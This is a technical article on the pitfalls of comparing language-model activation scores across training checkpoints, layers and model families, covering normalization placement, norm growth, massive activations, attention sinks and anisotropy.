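# Comparing activation measurements across training checkpoints, layers and model families

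## What is being compared when activations are compared?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. As it processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside these networks, and they use activations to detect things that the output does not show, or does not show yet, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the coming reply will flatter the user.

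Researchers often compare a harmfulness score before and after safety training, at layer 10 and layer 25, or in a Qwen model and a Gemma model. When the two scores differ, they conclude that one checkpoint, layer or model represents harmfulness more strongly than the other. That may be right, but one may simply have larger activations for reasons unrelated to harm.

### The residual stream and its normalization

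Nearly all current language models are transformers. The model's tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The number of entries in this vector is the model's width, *d*. The embeddings then pass through the layers, a dozen in a small model and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer usually has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Each block computes a vector for every position and adds it to the one already there.

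The residual stream is the running vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream at any depth as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Whatever a block adds stays in the sum until a later block cancels it. Later blocks respond nonlinearly to the stream, so doubling an activation may not double its effect. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, points out that adding a vector at one layer changes the output of every later block, so the change further on includes those differences as well as the added vector.

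An activation is therefore identified by its model, layer, token position and input. Researchers choose these differently. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) uses the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, while *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) averages it over all the tokens of the model's reply. Scores from these two methods would not be interchangeable even within one model.

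The last piece of machinery is the normalization layer, which brings a vector to a standard size. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and shift to each coordinate. The simpler RMSNorm skips the centering and the shift:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖ ⊙ g

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, g is the learned gain, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. If x doubles, the result stays the same.

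What this does to the stream depends on where the designers put it. Writing f for a block, the two classic placements are:

- post-norm: y = Norm(x + f(x))
- pre-norm: y = x + f(Norm(x))

The original transformer used post-norm. Pre-norm is now standard, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), because post-norm makes training unstable. The difference matters a lot when measuring activations, because post-norm rescales the stream itself after every block, whereas pre-norm rescales only the copy that the block takes as input. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) note in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* that the stream's norm is therefore bounded under post-norm and unbounded under pre-norm.

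A hybrid design, which *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) identifies in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, normalizes the block's output as well as its input, y = x + Norm(f(Norm(x))). In their experiments, this slowed the growth of the stream but did not stop it. Activation sizes vary widely across released models. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports maximums from hundreds to low thousands for Qwen3.5 models and 696,320 for Gemma3-27B-it.

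### Six numbers researchers compute

Let h be the residual-stream vector at some address. The simplest measurement of h is its **norm**, or length, ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + …).

Most other scores need a direction to measure along. A concept direction is usually a difference of two means:

v = mean of h over texts with the trait − mean of h over texts without it

For their "evil" direction, Moskvoretskii and colleagues prompted a model to write about a character who means harm and, separately, about a harmless one. A second model graded the results, and they kept only coherent passages that expressed the intended character. Then they averaged the activations of each set and subtracted. The **projection** of a new activation on this direction is

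p = h · v / ‖v‖

or how far h reaches along v. Dividing by the length of h as well gives the **cosine similarity**, cos(h, v) = h · v / (‖h‖ ‖v‖), which lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the angle.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. The **probe score** of a linear probe is w · h + b, the same arithmetic as a projection except that training chooses the weights w and the constant b. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) used both a difference of means, which needs no training, and weights from logistic regression and a support vector machine.

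A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activations out of a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. People call the dictionary entries features and try to give each a meaning. In the common design a **feature activation** is

z = max(0, w · (h − c) + b)

where w is the feature's own direction, c is a centering vector that all the features share, and b sets how strong the match must be before the feature switches on. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. They observe that the product w · h equals ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos(w, h), so a token with a long vector gets a high score even when the angle is mediocre. In their standard autoencoder, the features with no counterpart in a cosine-based one fired 22 times as often on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms as on the quarter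 with the smallest.

The sixth number describes a whole cloud of activations. **Effective dimension** measures how many directions the cloud really occupies. One version, the participation ratio, uses the variances λᵢ along the cloud's principal axes (the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix):

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The effective dimension equals 1 when all the variance lies along one line and *d*, the model's width, when the variance spreads evenly. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked a related measure, RankMe, through the training of OLMo and Pythia models. RankMe divides the same variances by their sum and takes the exponential of the entropy of the result. Its maximum is also *d*. Because both maximums depend on width, an effective dimension of 300 means something different in a model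 of width 768 than in one of width 4,096.

There is good evidence for comparing activations by cosine, since a pre-norm block receives little more than a direction. When Naihin and Stambler swapped the directions of random pairs of tokens, the model's predictions shifted 219 times as much as when they swapped the norms. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that probes on unit-length activations did about as well as probes on raw ones, and that probes given only the norm were near chance. On sentiment, however, Naihin and Stambler's standard autoencoder beat the cosine version by 3.5 points, which they attribute to magnitude carrying some of the signal. The harder problem is that an equal angle does not guarantee an equal amount of the property being measured.

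### The assumption behind the comparison

Every such score stands in for something nobody observes directly. The simplest way to write the relation down is

observed score = offset + slope × property + noise

or s = a + b·θ + e. Here θ is the property, for instance how strongly the model represents a text as hostile. The slope b is how many units of score one unit of property produces. The offset a is the score of a text with none of the property, which is seldom zero, because the average activation has some component along almost any direction one picks. The noise e covers whatever else about the text moves the score.

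For models A and B the difference in scores, leaving out noise, is

s_B − s_A = (a_B − a_A) + (b_B·θ_B − b_A·θ_A)

This reduces to b·(θ_B − θ_A), the quantity the researcher wants, only if the offsets are equal and the slopes are equal. Similarly, we can't tell from thermometer readings of 20 and 68 which of two rooms is warmer without knowing the scales. If the first reading is in Celsius and the second in Fahrenheit, the rooms are equally warm. Psychometricians call equality of offsets and slopes measurement invariance and have ways to test it, but papers on activations mostly assume it.

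An invented example shows what can go wrong. In checkpoint A, activations have a typical norm of 100. Texts with a certain trait have an average projection of 6 onto the trait's direction, neutral texts average 4, and the standard deviation within each group is 2. In checkpoint B, after more training, all these numbers have doubled. In checkpoint C, an alternative outcome of that training, only the trait texts have moved.

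| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical norm | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Mean projection, trait texts | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Mean projection, neutral texts | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Raw gap | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Gap ÷ norm | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Gap ÷ standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Training doubled the raw gap between trait and neutral texts in both B and C, so the two look equally successful by that measure, but in B the groups overlap exactly as much as they did in A. If neutral texts have θ = 0 and trait texts have θ = 1, then in the equation checkpoint A has offset 4 and slope 2, and B has offset 8 and slope 4. The property is the same in A and B, although neutral texts in B score higher than trait texts did in A.

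Researchers like to report gaps because subtracting the neutral mean removes the offset, but it leaves the slope unchanged. Dividing by the norm or the standard deviation removes the doubling here, but only because everything doubled.

Two explanations also fit all the numbers in checkpoint C's column. The trait texts may now carry twice as much of the property (θ = 2, slope still 2), or they may carry the same amount while the slope along this one direction has doubled (θ = 1, slope 4). To choose between them, a researcher needs something besides the scores, such as an input whose true level is the same in both checkpoints.

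The doubling doesn't change cosines. It doesn't change the participation ratio either, because every variance grows fourfold and the factor cancels. Scores with a built-in constant are affected most. For example, suppose a probe is fitted on checkpoint A with its threshold at 5, halfway between the groups. If the scores are normally distributed, it flags 69% of trait texts and 31% of neutral ones. On checkpoint B the same probe flags 96% and 77%, and an incautious reader would conclude that training had made the trait much more prevalent in the model. Sparse features have the same weakness. With c at zero, a feature whose match is 5 and whose constant is −6 is off in A, but in B the match is 10 and the feature is on. The count of active features can therefore rise even though no vector has changed direction.

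### Checkpoints, layers and families

How risky the assumption is depends on what the two sides share.

| Comparison | Coordinates | Width | Tokenizer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one run | inherited, with drift | same | same, apart from a few added tokens | same |
| Layers of one model | one stream, different blocks | same | same | different |
| Different families | unrelated | often different | usually different | often different |

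Two checkpoints of one run have the most in common, because the later one started from the earlier one's weights. A researcher can give both the same text and compare their activations position by position. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, used a fixed set of 12,000 prompts and responses for every checkpoint, so that a change in the measurements could not come from a change in the texts.

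Directions can drift during training even though each checkpoint inherits its coordinates from the one before. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona directions at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, and the earliest usable ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Some of that difference may come from the texts used to extract them, since each checkpoint wrote its own. The researchers stress that early directions still work when added to the finished model, and the statistics support this, but the sizes of the effects differ a good deal. The "evil" direction from 12.6 billion tokens into training raised the finished model's score by 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, while the one from the end of pretraining raised it by 11.30. Scoring both checkpoints along a single fixed direction would therefore measure one of them much better than the other.

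When layers of one model are compared, the text, tokenizer and width are the same. The coordinates are also the same in a sense, because each layer adds to the vector it receives. The layers differ in their stage of the computation and usually in the magnitude of the residual stream. Mohammad and Bayazıt account for magnitude by using cosines, and they fit a separate harm direction at every layer. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scores for harmful prompts are near zero up to about layer 8 and then rise to 0.4 or more, while scores for benign prompts stay around zero.

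This works well for telling harmful prompts from benign ones, because both are compared with the same direction at each layer. The further claim that harmful intent becomes clearer to the model with depth is less certain. It assumes that a cosine of 0.4 at layer 30 and a cosine of 0.1 at layer 10 are on the same scale, but the directions differ between layers, and so does everything else in the residual stream that affects the angle.

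Activations from different model families have no shared coordinate system by default. GPT-2-base has 12 layers and a width of 768, while GPT-J-6B has 28 layers and a width of 4,096. Because the widths differ, a direction from one model has no dot product with an activation from the other. Even if the widths were equal, coordinate 17 in one family would have no reason to correspond to coordinate 17 in another. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) randomly rotated the entire residual stream of a working model, adjusted the weights to match, and found its loss practically unchanged.

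Token positions don't line up across models either, so to compare several models on the same words, Vigneaux and colleagues traced each token back to the characters it covers and averaged the vectors that fall on each word. Depth also doesn't match across models. Their probes for sentence structure did best at point 16 of 26 along GPT-2's residual stream and at point 8 of 29 along GPT-J's.

One way to avoid these problems is to repeat the whole analysis within each family and compare the conclusions, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did with Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with its own tokenizer. The other is to learn a map from one model's activations to another's, as *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) does. It first subtracts each layer's mean and divides by its standard deviation so that layers with large activations do not dominate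 the fit. A score computed through such a map also includes the map's errors, which may well be larger for some concepts than for others.

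## Why do activations differ in size between layers, checkpoints and families?

The residual stream grows in magnitude from the first layer of a model to the last, and the largest activation in one model can be thousands of times the largest in another. Most of these differences come from how networks add, rescale and learn, and have little to do with harmfulness, sentiment or other properties researchers want to measure. In the equation s = a + b·θ + e, a larger residual stream usually increases both the offset a and the slope b.

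### Growth from layer to layer

In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer. Over 48 layers this compounds to 1.045⁴⁸ ≈ 8.3, so an activation's projection onto a direction would be about eight times larger in the last layer than in the first, even if the angle between them never changed. This early result, from 2023, already had exceptions. In GPT-2 small the norm grew faster than exponentially, and in some models from the research group EleutherAI it fell again in later layers.

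Each block in these models receives a normalized copy of the stream, so the growth can't come simply from larger inputs producing larger outputs. When researchers fed random vectors of standard size to GPT-2 XL's MLP blocks, the outputs still grew at about the 4.5% rate between layers 30 and 43, and the attention matrices grew at a similar rate with depth. So at least part of the growth comes from the weights, though it's less clear how much, because the random vectors switched on about four times as many neurons as real activations did.

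The leading explanation for norm growth across layers is that normalization makes old content easier to overshadow than to erase. To delete a vector v written by an earlier layer, a block would have to write exactly −v, but normalization rescales the block's input and removes the information about v's length in the stream. It is easier to write new content at a larger size, which shrinks v's share of the stream. For example, a vector of length 5 is 5% of a stream with norm 100. If the norm grows 4.5% per layer, it reaches about 375 after thirty layers, and the vector is then 1.3% of it. Nobody has tested this account directly, and the falling norms in the EleutherAI models suggest that networks can cancel old content to some extent.

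Activations in newer models also grow with depth, often by more. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) describes growth of several orders of magnitude between the embedding and the final layers as typical of transformers. In 16 models from 9 families, it found that the learned gains of the normalization layers also change systematically with depth. In LLaMA-2 7B, about 99% of the gain coordinates follow one shared, rising curve, while the remaining 1% rotate the gain vector by about 143° from the first layer to the last.

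Srivastava and Kanan interpret this pattern as a code by which the network represents depth. The pattern also fits a simpler explanation. Later blocks must write larger vectors to have any effect on a larger stream, and a larger input gain is one way to produce them. Srivastava and Kanan's own architecture gives this explanation some support, because it has separate gains on the input and output of every block, and training lowered the input gains and raised the output gains.

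### What the placement of normalization changes

Kim and colleagues trained models of 400 million to 3.2 billion parameters with each of the three normalization placements: post-norm, pre-norm and the hybrid that normalizes both input and output. In the post-norm models, the variance of the residual stream stayed roughly constant with depth. In the pre-norm models, it rose about linearly with depth at initialization but exponentially once training was under way, so measuring only an untrained network would have missed the exponential growth.

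The hybrid falls in between. If normalization gives every block's output about the same variance β, then

Var(xₗ₊₁) ≈ Var(xₗ) + β

and the variance grows linearly, which means that the norm grows roughly with the square root of depth. From layer 10 to layer 40 it would about double, compared with a factor of 3.7 at GPT-2 XL's rate. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves bounds on the growth for this design. The bounds depend on the learned gains of the output normalization, however, and nothing keeps those gains small.

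OLMo 2 does not quite fit the hybrid, although Kim and colleagues classify it that way. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' technical report, gives the attention step as x + RMSNorm(Attention(x)) and the MLP step in the same form. Neither step normalizes its input, so both receive the residual stream at its actual size, and arguments that assume a normalized input need checking before they are applied to OLMo 2.

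Growth also means that the same update turns the stream less in a later layer, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out. An update of length 10 at right angles to the stream rotates it by 18° if the stream's norm is 30, but by only 3° if the norm is 200. A small change of angle between two late layers may therefore mean only that the stream was already long.

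Several recent designs alter the residual stream. The norm-agnostic design keeps the norm in a separate channel, so each layer's contribution no longer depends on it. This also reduced outliers. Srivastava and Kanan describe two other designs. Attention Residuals replaces the plain sum of layer outputs with a learned weighting that keeps the magnitude bounded. Hyper-Connections splits the stream into several parallel ones, so a researcher must decide which to measure or how to combine them. LayerRoPE, by contrast, lets the stream grow. At 1.3 billion parameters, the stream's variance was 4 to 100 times that of the model LayerRoPE was built on. As these designs spread, activation sizes will probably become even less comparable between architectures.

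### How size changes during training

The largest values in a network are its massive activations, single coordinates that are far larger than the others at a few tokens. The usual definition, the Sun criterion, requires an absolute value above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median coordinate. Massive activations tend to occur at attention sinks, which are tokens with little content, most often the first, that receive surplus attention. The surplus arises because an attention head's weights must add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant.

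McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, followed these coordinates through training. They trained a 51-million-parameter model with checkpoints every 500 steps, and also analyzed published checkpoints of six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tracked the largest coordinate at the sink instead of using the fixed thresholds, because small models show the same pattern at lower values.

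Which coordinates become massive depends on the random seed. In three runs of Pythia-410m, the three largest coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in the first, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the main run, the massive coordinates had stopped changing by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Later checkpoints from that run therefore share their massive coordinates, but reruns of the same training recipe generally do not.

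**Growth and peak.** The experiments show that weight decay opposes the growth of massive coordinates, although the paper's title includes the phrase "weight-decay-driven growth". At each step, the AdamW optimizer applies an update that lowers the loss, and also shrinks the weights by a small fraction set by the decay coefficient λ. The weights that produce a massive coordinate grow as long as the update increases them by more than the decay shrinks them.

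AdamW divides each gradient by its own typical size, so a small but steady gradient can have a large effect. In Pythia-410m, the gradient's push on the large coordinates was about 0.0001 before this rescaling, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01. After rescaling, the push was larger than the coefficient.

To test the role of weight decay, McClendon and colleagues took the 51-million-parameter model near its peak and continued training for 8,000 steps with and without it. The median activation size at the sink kept rising without decay, but with decay it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate fell on schedule. This is good causal evidence of decay's effect on overall scale in a small model. The massive activation was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it levelled off without declining.

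They also varied λ between 0.05 and 0.4. With more decay, the peak came earlier and its height fell roughly in proportion to 1/√λ, so four times the decay halves the peak. To derive this relation in their model, they assume that the push on a coordinate of size m is proportional to 1/m. The fractional growth rate is then proportional to 1/m², and growth stops where that rate equals λ. They chose the 1/m form to fit the measured peaks, so the fit does not independently confirm it.

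After the peak, at the standard decay setting, the norm of the weights writing the massive coordinate kept growing, from 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation they produced per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2. McClendon and colleagues have no explanation for this.

Later in training, the sink token's squared norm becomes concentrated in a few coordinates. In Pythia-410m, the share in the top three rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000, as middle-ranked coordinates shrank one after another. It is not known why some coordinates shrink and others don't.

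Two reasonable measures of the same massive activation can move in opposite directions between checkpoints. In layer 5 of the small model, the largest coordinate peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank, but its ratio to the median kept rising to about 400 because the median shrank faster. Whether later training appears to strengthen the massive activation therefore depends on whether a paper reports the ratio or the raw value.

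Something similar may be happening in Ling-mini, a much larger model whose developers released four checkpoints from one training run. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* reports these values:

| Training tokens | Largest activation | Median coordinate at that token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 7,648 | 3.59 | 2,130 |
| 10 trillion | 9,024 | 3.39 | 2,662 |
| 15 trillion | 9,600 | 4.06 | 2,365 |
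| 20 trillion | 10,240 | 1.32 | 7,758 |

The largest activation rose by 34% overall. Between the last two checkpoints it rose by 7%, but its ratio to the median more than tripled because the median fell. The values may come from different layers, which could account for some of the median's drop. There is no sign of the decline that McClendon and colleagues saw in the 51-million-parameter model, so large models may not follow the same pattern of a peak and then a fall.

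Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, has a more local effect. The same survey compared Qwen2.5 models before and after it. The overall maximum stayed at 7,968 in the 1.5B model, rose slightly from 13,248 to 13,312 in the 7B model, and fell from 30,848 to 22,144 in the 32B model. Middle-layer peaks barely changed at any size. Most of the change was in the late layers, where peaks tended to shrink. A base model and its instruction-tuned version may therefore be on nearly the same scale at layer 15 but on different scales near the output. Three pairs from one family don't establish a general rule, but they are a reason to check each layer.

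### Differences between families

The survey is also the best available evidence on differences between families. It covers 27 checkpoints from 8 families, all run on the same 5,000 texts, which contain about 19.5 million tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and other material. Each family used its own tokenizer, and the software recorded activations at the same six types of location in every model. To check that the maximums did not depend on a few unusual texts, the researchers repeated the measurement on random subsets for four models. The results varied by at most about 10%, far less than the differences between families.

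| Model | Largest activation | Value that 10% of activations exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 5.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 3.61 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,656 | 6.11 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 157,696 | 298.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 316.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43,008 | 12.0 |

These figures come from one representative layer per model, and the layers are at different depths, but the two columns clearly rank the models differently. Qwen3-8B has a maximum 18 times that of Qwen3.5-9B, but its 10% mark is only a quarter as high. Both numbers are high in the two largest Gemma models, so their ordinary activations are large as well as their outliers. The maximum matters most to engineers who store activations at low precision, because the number format has to cover it. It is a poor guide for interpretability researchers who want to know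 the scale of a typical projection.

Larger models within a family usually have higher maximum activations, but Gemma 2 is an exception, with maximums of 2,992 at 2B, 1,656 at 9B and 157,696 at 27B. At similar sizes, maximums rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then dropped sharply in Qwen3.5. Of the 24 checkpoints in the main analysis, 20 met the Sun criterion. Three of the four that failed were Qwen3.5 models with small activations overall. The fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had a peak of 7,968 but failed because its other coordinates were also large. The median at the same token was 13.9, which made the peak about 574 times the median.

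Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLP blocks, had much lower peaks in the two direct comparisons available. Qwen3-30B-A3B peaked 23.4 times lower than the ordinary ("dense") Qwen3-32B, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B peaked 14.0 times lower than Qwen3.5-27B. However, GPT-OSS-20B, also a mixture of experts, has a higher peak than any dense Qwen model in the survey. Two pairs from one developer aren't enough to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the rest of the training recipe.

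The growth over depth also takes two forms. In Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, the layer-by-layer maximum jumps in an early or middle layer and then plateaus. In Qwen3.5 and Gemma, it grows gradually and often peaks in a late layer. The curves were sorted by eye, so the boundary between the two types is imprecise. The difference still affects any comparison at matched depth, because halfway through the layers one model may have reached its full scale while another has most of its growth ahead.

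Activations in Gemma-2-27B reach 157,696, which is surprising because Gemma 2 normalizes the output of every block, and this should restrain growth. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that output normalization suppressed massive activations while leaving attention sinks almost unchanged. The learned gains could explain Gemma's large values. Without them, RMSNorm limits each coordinate of its output to √d, about 68 at the model's width of 4,608. The model has 46 layers with two blocks each, so if the gains were all 1, a coordinate could grow by at most 92 × 68 ≈ 6,250 on top of the embedding. To reach 157,696, the gains on that coordinate must average at least 25. Normalizing block outputs therefore limits the size of the residual stream only as far as training keeps the gains small. It is not known why training made them large in this model and not in Gemma-2-9B.

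### Spread within a layer, and the first token

Within one layer of one model, activation norms vary little, at least at the last token of a text. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) measured them on 5,918 question-and-answer pairs and found a standard deviation between 2.5% and 7.3% of the mean in its four main models. Some single layers varied more, up to 16.5% in the first three layers of Falcon-7B and 14.6% in a later layer of GPT-OSS-20B. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) found 2% to 4% in seven models, but used only 40 prompts with tightly constrained wording.

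Guda attributes the uniformity partly to normalization layers. This is doubtful for pre-norm models, where those layers rescale only the copy that a block receives. High dimension is a more plausible explanation. If the coordinates of a vector of width d were independent and normally distributed, its norm would vary by about 1/√(2d), or 1.1% when d is 4,096. The spread in Guda's models was roughly two to three times this, and it shrank with width at about the predicted rate.

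Both studies compared last tokens with last tokens. Activation sizes can differ far more between token positions, especially between the first token and the rest. In GPT-2 XL, the first token's norm rises sharply in the early layers, stays far above the other tokens' norms, and dips near the last layers, while the other norms grow steadily. The first token serves as the attention sink. It also has no earlier tokens to draw on, so its activation is the same whatever text follows. Many tokenizers put a special start marker first, which makes the first activation identical in every text, so it carries no information about the text.

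Including this token can make an average misleading. If the first token in a 512-token text has norm 10,000 and the others have norm 100, the mean norm is 119 and the root-mean-square norm is 453. If further training doubles the first token's norm and changes nothing else, the root-mean-square norm rises to 890, and the model's activations seem to have nearly doubled in size. The same token can also distort cosines and dimension counts.

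Dropping position 0 from averages and reporting it separately is usually enough to handle the sink. However, McClendon and colleagues found that the sink's position varied with the random seed, and it can also fall on punctuation or other delimiters. Some tokenizers add no start marker, so position 0 holds the first token of the text. It is safer to check the norm at every position in each model, identify the outlying tokens by size, and exclude the same stretch of text from both sides of the comparison.

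## How do a few dominant dimensions distort cosines, projections and dimension counts?

Cosine removes differences in overall activation size between models, because doubling every coordinate of an activation leaves its cosines unchanged, but it doesn't correct for one coordinate growing while the others stay the same. A single massive coordinate can account for nearly all of the cosine between two activations, and it can make activations that vary in many ways look one-dimensional.

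### How much of a cosine comes from one coordinate

In a space of several hundred dimensions, two vectors pointing in random directions are almost at right angles, so their cosine is close to 0. Activations behave differently. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that the word vectors in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, three early language models, favor some directions over others. Ethayarajh defined anisotropy as the expected cosine similarity of two randomly sampled tokens:

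A = E[cos(u, v)]

If u and v are drawn independently, A equals the squared length of the mean activation after each activation is scaled to unit length. High anisotropy therefore means that activations share a large component, which could be spread across all coordinates or lie along just one.

To find out which, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one term per coordinate:

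cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

They averaged each term over 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The four transformers they tested represent each token with 768 coordinates, while Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give every word one fixed vector, use 300.

| Model | Anisotropy | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% |
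| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 7 | 0.705 | 73% | 95% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 8% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 30% |

In XLNet's last layer, the coordinate responsible has an average value of 180, while the others average about −0.08.

A single large coordinate can make unrelated texts look similar. Suppose activations have 100 independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, plus one coordinate that equals 30 for every text. Each vector's squared length is about 100 + 30² = 1,000. For two unrelated texts, the products of the ordinary coordinates roughly cancel and the constant coordinate adds 900 to the dot product, so the cosine is about 900/1,000 = 0.9. Without the constant coordinate, the cosine would be about 0, give or take 0.1.

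Now suppose the texts are related, so that the 100 ordinary coordinates on their own have a cosine of r. The full cosine is then about

0.9 + 0.1 · r

With the shared coordinate, the score s = a + b·θ has an offset a of 0.9 and a slope b of 0.1, where θ is the cosine on the ordinary coordinates. Two texts with θ = 0.5 score 0.95, only slightly above the 0.90 of an unrelated pair.

This compression preserves the order of the pairs, so cosine can still work well within one layer of one model. Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, studied a speech model with a dominant coordinate in nearly every layer. For each recorded Spanish word, they used cosines to rank 1,000 spoken sentences, ten of which contained the word, by how well part of each sentence matched the recording. With the model's best layer, 54.7%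 of the top ten results were correct, against 16.8% with standard acoustic features. Both figures include the sentence the recorded word came from. The search worked even in the last layers, where almost all the cosines were nearly equal.

The order of pairs by similarity is reliable only if the dominant coordinate has about the same value for every token. A coordinate that averages zero but varies widely adds little to anisotropy, yet it can determine which pairs look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel recomputed the cosines without the coordinate that contributed most to anisotropy. The new cosines explained 99.8% of the variance in the original ones for Word2Vec, but only 4.6% in BERT's layer 11 and 2.8% in XLNet's last layer. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% after one coordinate was removed and 23% after three were removed.

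Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared cosine with other similarity measures on 19 text encoders and seven datasets of labeled sentence pairs. In nine of the encoders, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. For those nine, similarity scores based on the rank order of the coordinates agreed with the labels better than cosine did, by 0.053 in rank correlation. For the other ten, no alternative gave a useful improvement over cosine. GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences.

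Removing the ten strongest principal directions from the nine encoders raised cosine's average correlation with the labels from 0.32 to 0.42 and erased 87% of the best alternative's advantage over cosine. Removing ten random directions erased only 10%. This is fairly strong evidence that the dominant directions cause the problem, although removing them also removes any other information they carry.

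Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the coordinates that dominate the cosine also dominate the model's computation. They set coordinates to zero one at a time in the last four layers and measured the change in the predictions. The coordinates with the largest share of the cosine did not have a matching share of the effect, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. Removing such coordinates can still harm the model, as Kovaleva and colleagues (2021), whom Parupudi cites, found for outlier dimensions in BERT.

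### Is anisotropy built into self-attention?

Researchers disagree about whether anisotropy comes with the transformer architecture. If it does, two transformers might have similar amounts of it, and some of the distortion might cancel in a comparison.

One explanation attributes anisotropy to rare tokens. Next-token training lowers the scores of tokens that are not the answer. Rare tokens are hardly ever the answer, so their embeddings all drift in the same direction. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) traces the drift to the optimizer. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the token embeddings sum to zero, so the average embedding stays where it is. Adam divides each token's update by that token's own typical gradient size, so the updates no longer cancel and the average moves. Using one shared divisor for all tokens restores the cancellation. This accounts for anisotropy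 in the embeddings, but it's less clear how much it explains anisotropy in deeper layers.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that rare tokens cannot fully explain anisotropy. They found substantial anisotropy in models that work on characters or bytes and have no rare subwords, and the models that also predict characters or bytes seemed to have even more. Speech models had average cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most convolutional vision networks, which don't use attention, had almost no anisotropy.

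They also tested an untrained BERT block on random embeddings with a common vector added to all of them. The outputs were slightly more similar to one another than the inputs were, whatever the size of the added vector. Larger added vectors made attention sharper, concentrating it on fewer tokens. Dot products between queries and keys set the attention weights. In checkpoints of a BERT model, the average query and the average key drifted along a common line as attention sharpened during training. They propose that sharp attention needs large dot products, and that a shared drift is an easy way to produce them.

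The evidence supports a role for attention in anisotropy, but calling anisotropy "inherent" to attention is too strong. Two vision transformers tested in the paper are counterexamples, because MiT was close to isotropic and ViT had low average cosines in all its layers. ResNet-50, a convolutional network without attention, was anisotropic. The observations of queries and keys during training come from a single text model.

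Godey and colleagues also report that in GPT-2 and several speech models, anisotropy did not correlate across layers with the length of the average activation. This suggests that something other than a shared drift was involved, but that length also depends on the overall scale of each layer. If we rescale activations to unit length, anisotropy and shared drift are the same thing by the identity above.

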